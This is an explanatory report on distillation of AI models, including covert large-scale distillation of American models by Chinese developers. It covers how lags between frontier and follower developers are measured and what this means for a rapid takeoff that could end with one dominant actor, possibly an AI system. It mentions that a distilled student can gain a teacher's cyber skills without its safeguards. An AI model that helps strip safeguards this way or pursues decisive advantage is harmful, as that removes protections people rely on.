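# Distillation and the durability of a frontier AI lead during a rapid takeoff

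## What are distillation, a frontier lead and a rapid takeoff?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. They can also distill a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training on the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable models, accuse Chinese competitors of doing this through disguised accounts.

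Frontier developers, those with the best models, have so far kept a lead of some months over the rest. Some researchers expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. How much a lead of months would matter then depends partly on how easily other developers can copy the leading models, including by distillation.

### How developers make a language model

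A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The parameters start out random. Developers typically set them in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training, a division that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses.

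During pretraining the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the parameters, D for the collection of texts, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. The logarithm is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it falls steeply as that probability approaches 0, so a model does well only if it rarely gives a low probability to what people in fact wrote. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it continues texts and does not reliably answer questions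 or follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, making each response more likely given its instruction. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls RL with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A task with an automatic way to score attempts is an RL environment. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is their reasoning trace, which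 developers often hide from users or show only in summary.

Real training runs are less orderly than this. Developers go back and forth between post-training and testing, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats fixed texts and model-generated text as inputs to one common procedure, which developers can mix in any order. The three steps still help show where a teacher can be used. A developer can add text that a teacher wrote to the pretraining collection. In fine-tuning, the teacher's answers, with or without its reasoning, can replace responses that people would otherwise write. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can invent the tasks or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes competitors using its Claude models for both of these reinforcement learning roles. They had Claude score answers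 against a list of criteria, and they collected tens of thousands of tasks.

### What distillation is

Distillation got its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which sought a way to avoid running large ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It is usually more accurate than any single member, but running it for many users takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble. Hinton and his co-authors at Google found a more general way to do this.

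Distillation relies on a trained model's output containing more information than an ordinary label. The label for a photograph might identify it only as a BMW. A trained image classifier gives a probability for every class it knows, so for the same photograph it will give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratios between these probabilities carry information about which things resemble each other. The student can learn from them as well as from the correct label.

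The difficulty is that the small probabilities are often too small to affect training. A classifier first computes a raw score z_i for each class i and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, and a student would learn little beyond "BMW". At a temperature of 5, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn from all three. Hinton and colleagues generated these softened targets from the large model, trained the student at the same raised temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when using the trained student.

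On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when the researchers also trained it to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It did badly on 3s until they adjusted a single parameter, after which it recognized 98.6% of them. That figure is somewhat inflated because they tuned the parameter on the test set. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had given the smaller network enough information to recognize a 3. In speech recognition, a single model trained to match an ensemble of ten kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy over one model.

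The same procedure works for language models, since predicting the next token is also a choice among classes. A developer that owns the teacher can train its student to match the full set of probabilities. An outsider usually cannot, because it reaches the teacher through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software gets paid access to a company's models, and many providers now restrict the probabilities the API returns. The usual form of distillation is therefore simpler. As Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. If the teacher's reasoning traces are available, the student can also learn from them how to break a problem into steps.

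Distillation can work at a small scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had already been pretrained, so the student model did not have to start from scratch, and the procedure did not require it to be a smaller version of the teacher.

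Distillation appeals to a copier because the teacher's developer has already searched for approaches that work. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a task many times before it finds an approach that earns the reward, whereas a teacher's answer gives the student a finished attempt. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that one expensive query could be used repeatedly in this way. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves that distillation can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch, but its algorithms read the teacher's trained parameters, which a competitor with only API access does not have.

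### Routine and adversarial distillation

In routine distillation, a developer distills its own model, typically to sell a smaller, cheaper version. Distillation is adversarial when a developer uses the same training to distill a competitor's model without permission, usually at scale and through disguised accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use both restrict using their models' output to train competing systems. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises a safety concern as well as the commercial one, because a student can pick up a teacher's skill at, say, finding software vulnerabilities without acquiring the safeguards that limit what the teacher will help with.

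Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that copying capabilities this way takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, but it gave no figure for the saving and has a commercial interest in the claim. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which likewise acknowledged distillation as a legitimate research technique but condemned its covert use on an industrial scale.

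The line is hard to apply in practice. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to the Reuters investigation, and Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as standard practice while saying they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can download its parameters and run it, so nobody needed a disguised account to use it.

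### Lead, lag and gap

The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and a follower is a developer behind it. The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's at one moment, measured as a difference in score or as a ratio.

Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some test today, frontier scores have been rising by 10 points a year, and the follower's model scores 95. The gap is 5 points, and the lag is six months because the leader scored 95 six months ago. If frontier scores had instead been rising by 40 points a year, a follower with the same six-month lag would score 80, and the gap would be 20 points.

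The word "lag" is also ambiguous. The six months in this example is the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the follower in the first case gains only 5 points a year, it will need a year to get from 95 to 100. The two lags are equal only when the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did.

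Public discussion uses both time lags and score gaps, often side by side. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports a backward-looking lag, with China's best models scoring about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a score gap. On an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Converting that 18-point gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the index have been changing.

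Lags matter to policy because they limit how far a leader can slow down for safety without losing its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument about American companies and China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Distillation is also only one of the things that determine the size of the lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers build with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, purchased RL environments and espionage as well as distillation.

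### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, which would then design even better ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress by improving software, without a matching growth in computing hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats this as the classic case. It depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two opposing forces in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better systems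 do better research, which produces better systems, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if the first force is stronger. Forethought judges that it plausibly is, but notes that the loop would be slowed by the time needed to train each new model and by a fixed stock of chips, which limits how many experiments researchers can run.

Meanwhile, the most capable system may not be for sale. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, including for AI research, whether or not outsiders can use it. The release delay is the time between that first internal use and the model's availability to outsiders. A withheld model is a finished model that its developer does not release, or releases only to selected users or with some capabilities removed.

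A takeoff can end in a unipolar outcome, with one dominant actor, or in a multipolar one, with several of comparable power. An actor might be a company, a government or an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world.

### The question

Copying lets a follower skip work the leader had to do, such as running failed experiments and searching for good training tasks. A follower that can train on the newest model's outputs may not have to repeat the steps that led to that model. But followers can't distill a model that nobody outside can query, and a leader using its best model to build the next one might choose to keep it internal. So far the best followers have stayed within months of the leader, while the leader was selling access to most of what it made. It is uncertain whether they would still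 do so once models produce most of the training data and research behind their successors, and whether staying within months would be enough to prevent a single developer from pulling decisively ahead.

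## How far behind are followers, and is the gap closing?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best followers between six weeks and seven months behind the leader. Much of that spread comes from differences in which companies analysts count as followers, which tests they use, and how they compare models released on different days. Estimates based on broad sets of tests mostly fall between four and seven months and give no clear sign that the gap is closing, though some narrower measures do show it closing.

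Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, and most of the best closed ones come from the United States.

### Measuring one model's lag

In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot published its scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had launched Sol only a week earlier, so Moonshot seemed to have almost caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in several ways and got very different answers.

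| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| K3 and the nearest American releases, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Chinese and American trend lines, Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
| K3 and the nearest American releases, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Chinese and American trend lines, Epoch Capabilities Index | 6.1 |
| Release of Claude Mythos Preview until Moonshot's trend line reaches its score | 8.6 |
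| Release of Claude Mythos Preview until the Chinese trend line reaches its score | 11 |

The first four rows are backward-looking lags. The first is a range because leaders release models in steps. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 and Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, scored lower, and Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, scored higher, so the American frontier passed K3's level 37 to 49 days before K3's release. The alternative is to draw a smooth curve through each country's best models and measure the distance between the curves. This method depends less on when models happen to be released, but it reacts slowly if a follower breaks its trend. The analyst preferred the curves but conceded that they could be unfair to K3.

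The choice of index matters more. The Artificial Analysis index averages nine tests using weights that the company sets, and tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools) and of short coding problems make up 58% of the total. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch does not set weights by hand. It treats capability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from whatever benchmarks a model has taken, using a method from educational testing. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

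$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right]}$$

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α_b describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. In Anthropic's version of the index, the fitted values predict a score just under 50% for Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its actual score was 50.4%.

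The Artificial Analysis index also cannot exceed 100, whereas the ECI has no ceiling. If scores follow the curve above, moving from 80 to 90 takes twice the gain in capability that moving from 50 to 60 does, so the leader appears to slow down first and the follower appears to close in. Even after the analyst mathematically undid this compression, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, still showed faster peak progress on the Artificial Analysis index than the American companies.

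K3 was also weaker on some of the tests that go into the ECI. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The analyst had expected an ECI of about 158.3, based on K3's Artificial Analysis score and the usual relation between the two indexes, but the first benchmark results gave 155.5. The 2.8-point difference is within the margin of error, but it equals about two and a half months of frontier progress. In Epoch's data, the frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month.

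The last two rows of the table show forward-looking lags behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing and did not put on general sale. Anthropic gave a score only on its own version of the index, which the analyst converted to an ECI of about 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 166. Mythos Preview does not affect K3's backward-looking lag because it is far above K3's level. To estimate the forward-looking lags, the analyst extended the trend lines, which reach 161 in late December 2026 for Moonshot and in March 2027 for the Chinese frontier. These lags are counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. Counted from K3's announcement in July, the waits are about five and eight months.

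The indexes also disagree about whether the gap is closing. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend line for Chinese models passes the American one in late 2027, but on the ECI the lines never cross. Anthropic's ECI score has been rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, against about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for both Moonshot and OpenAI. So on this broader measure, the strongest Chinese developers are keeping pace with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic.

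### Estimates over longer periods

The lag measured from a single model depends on when that model was released, so Epoch AI averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 ECI points.

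The lag estimate depends heavily on how that method defines "significantly." The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that is probably worse than its rival can pass this test. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. That figure also fits the size of the gap better, since 8 points at 1.1 points a month is about seven months of frontier progress.

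An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The lag has grown by a month since then, but the choice of rule alone moves the estimate by two months. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening and no evidence that it is closing.

Comparing countries gives longer lags. Epoch has also estimated that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a headline on the discussion site Hacker News. 80,000 Hours reported a similar lag of six and a half months. Open models and Chinese models are different groups, since Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. Meta's models probably account for some of the difference between the three-month and seven-month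 lags.

The best case that the gap is closing comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole history of language models, because developers train toward each benchmark until it stops distinguishing between models. They split that history into three eras, chose benchmarks for each, and ran most of the tests themselves. They averaged the scores, scaling each era's best result to 100.

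In the first era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. Llama-3.1-405B became the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling it. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched after 8.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues date the third era, of agents, from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. Each catch-up took roughly half as long as the one before.

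The halving rests on only three eras and depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Counting from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months in the second era to 6 in the third. The calculation also measures how long followers take to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have released newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first. Followers may well be getting quicker at copying each new kind of model without getting any closer to the newest one, which would reconcile the halving with Epoch's nearly flat average.

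Cyber skills are a useful check because governments test them with their own tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best models from four months earlier. On longer exercises, the lag was nearly seven months. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

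The lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the network exercises as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

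By October the narrowing was harder to see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. These tests differ from AISI's, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) does find convergence, measured in scores rather than months, on the public leaderboard LM Arena. People on LM Arena see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes are used to give each model a rating like a chess player's. From July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Because one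 developer can hold several places, the paper also counts the developers within 100 points of the leader, and there were 2.4 times as many at the end of the period as at the start.

They found that developers improve most in the categories, such as coding or mathematics, where they trail their best rival the most. When a developer trailed by 10 points more in a category, its next release gained on average 4.8 points more there. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

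This is good evidence that the top of the field is more crowded. It is weaker evidence about lags, because the gaps in points would also shrink if ratings at the top rose more slowly. Votes also reflect what people like in an answer, and many everyday questions no longer distinguish the best model from the tenth best.

### Measurements from late 2026

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

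EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links these two figures to the Progress Index, a measure launched in late October. The same article reports that K3.1 Pro scores 46 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. The gap to Claude Fable 5.2 is 18 points. A lag measured back to when the leaders were at a follower's current level does not show how far they have advanced since.

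In June, the analyst yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but added that this was not the distance to the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60.

Artificial Analysis scores from different months are not comparable because the company keeps revising the index. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, and 44 in the company's July report on K3. K3 scored 57 in July, and its improved successor scored about 10 points less in December. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in the autumn so that developers cannot train on most of the test. K3 trailed Fable 5 by only 3 points in July, and the gap looks much wider on the new index.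 New American models explain some of the widening. The rebuild would also explain some of it if followers had trained on the old tests more than the leaders had, but the total scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### What public benchmarks miss

Developers can train for public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues say they usually do this by building reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. On Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, K3 scored higher than Fable 5, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into the public ones, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

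Tests that attract less attention sometimes show longer lags. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it.

K3's results cannot all come from training to the test, however, because it came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private evaluation of long office tasks. Its strengths seem real but uneven. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks contained 24 tests of vision and agent skills, no cyber or biology tests, and little serious mathematics, which is where Epoch found K3 weak.

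Most capability scores also leave out the cost of achieving them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from remarks by the chief executive of Cursor, a maker of coding software, that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot needed a model nearly twice the size to get similar results, and the same chips would run fewer copies of it. Yet K3 was cheaper to use, at $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. AISI's long cyber exercises cost about $46 a run with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But prices include profit margins, and American developers' margins may be higher. Outsiders do not know either side's running costs, so they cannot say how much efficiency would add to the lag.

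Every lag in this section is measured from release dates, so it leaves out models that developers have not released. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that this may also make its estimate too short. If Anthropic has a model for three months before releasing it and Moonshot releases its own after one, the real lag is two months longer than the measured one. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so the published trends may not be badly distorted so far. But if leaders began to hold models back for longer, the measured lag could stay at four months while the real lag kept growing.

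## What can a follower learn from a stronger model's outputs?

A follower that can query a leader's released model can collect answers, reasoning traces, records of the model using tools, judgments of the follower's own attempts, and new tasks to practice on. A student model that only copies this material usually performs worse than its teacher. Students that copy first and then practice on their own get closer, and one matched its teacher on a mathematics contest.

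### What the teacher supplies

Final answers are the simplest material to learn from, and fine-tuning on them works well for anything visible in the reply, such as facts, format and language. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* describes an April 2025 study in which Alibaba researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce training data in languages other than Chinese, then refined and evaluated the answers before using them. But the final answer to a hard problem doesn't show the student model how to reach it.

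Reasoning traces show how the teacher reached its answer, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the question, trace and answer together. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) notes that larger models trained to reason seem to reach levels of performance that models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions cannot. The detail in the traces also helps. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open-weight teachers generate about 283,000 correct traces each, and had other models compress the traces to between 9% and 21% of their length. Training on the compressed traces was two to nearly eight times faster, and the students gave much shorter responses. But the full traces produced the most accurate students at every scale and with both teachers. The summaries that closed services show to users are also compressed traces, so a follower that trains on them probably loses some accuracy too.

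The number of different questions seems to matter much less. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained students on 64,000 traces, split in ways that ranged from 500 questions with 128 traces each to 16,000 questions with 4 each. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, averaged between 43.8% and 44.4% on five mathematics tests with every split. In mathematics at least, a few hundred questions can be enough for a follower, although it still has to collect many traces for each.

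When a model works as an agent, it takes a series of actions, such as opening a file, editing a program or running a test, and gets a result after each one. The student learns to predict the teacher's next action from everything that has happened so far. Users often see these actions even when the service hides the reasoning between them, because their own software carries out the actions.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) showed that a model can learn a good deal from a stronger model's actions without seeing its reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B on only the actions of Qwen3.6-27B, and its success rate on AppWorld, a test of tasks that span several apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the visible outputs of a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI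 provides. It reached 48% on AppWorld and went from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. But the student was small and began near zero, so these results do not show how much a follower's best model, which can already do most such tasks, would gain from the same data.

A teacher's judgments can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), so a student can learn from a teacher without seeing its answers. Developers call a model in this role an autograder, and it lets them use RL on work that has no automatic check, such as an essay or a legal memo. *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, warns that a follower can also prompt the grader to explain how it identifies errors and weighs different factors. The follower can then train on the explanations as well as the scores.

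A teacher model can also write tasks for the student. It might invent a programming problem and the tests a correct program must pass, which together make a complete RL environment. The student has to find its own solution, so the teacher's skill at solving the problem does not directly limit what the student can learn from it. But if a wrong program can pass the tests, RL will teach the student to write that program.

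### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

How the developer trains the student depends on whether it can see the teacher's probabilities. Let p be the probability that the teacher gives to a token and q_θ the probability that the student gives to it, where θ stands for the student's parameters. A developer that has all of the teacher's probabilities can minimize

$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

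where x_{<t} is the text so far and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the teacher and the student give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. A developer that has only text written by the teacher minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\sum_t \log q_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

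This is the pretraining objective with a minus sign in front, applied to text that the teacher wrote.

If the teacher generates the text in both cases, the two objectives have the same solution. At each position the teacher samples token v with probability p(v), so the average of −log q_θ(x_t) is −Σ p(v) log q_θ(v). That equals the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited text and a large enough student, both methods would produce a copy of the teacher.

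A student learns more from each token when it sees the teacher's full probabilities than when it sees only text. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A student that sees the probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while one that sees only text gets one word. Estimating the 30% to within about 3 points would then take some 230 samples with exactly the same preceding text, which almost never recurs beyond the first few words of a reply. The student has to generalize from similar passages instead, so it needs much more data.

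Closed services restrict the probabilities they return, so in practice a follower can learn only from their text. Learning from text has the advantage that the student model can divide words into tokens differently from the teacher, whereas comparing probabilities directly requires a shared vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies. Someone who downloads an open-weight teacher can use either method.

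### From copied style to copied skill

Early attempts to train models on a stronger model's text had disappointing results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had hardly improved them, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming as accurate. The researchers concluded that people who wanted better open models should work on better base models.

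Since then the base models have improved a great deal, and teachers have started to produce long reasoning traces. The best-documented result comes from DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the students' scores beside R1's own:

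| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a contest for strong American high school students, MATH is a broader and easier set of competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token, and R1 has many more in total.

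The students learned a lot. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the two smallest alongside the models they started from. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 11.3% to 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 20.7% to 52.3%. These gains are far larger than the students' margins of error, which are wide (4.8 and 6.3 points) because the contest has only 30 problems. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

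Smaller students did worse, especially on GPQA. Between the largest and the smallest student, the MATH score fell by about 10 points and the GPQA score by 28. The smallest student scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. This is probably because a small model can hold a method for solving equations but not a large stock of scientific facts. The smallest student also started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, which probably raised its AIME and MATH scores. Epoch AI points to a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tests that rely on recalling knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills.

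But better training can loosen the limit that size imposes, at least in mathematics. A few months after R1, Alibaba released Qwen3-4B, an eighth the size of the largest R1 student. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it scored slightly higher than that student on the 2024 AIME (73.8% against 72.6%) and much higher on the 2025 contest (65.6% against 49.6%). It still trailed on GPQA, a science benchmark (55.9% against 62.1%).

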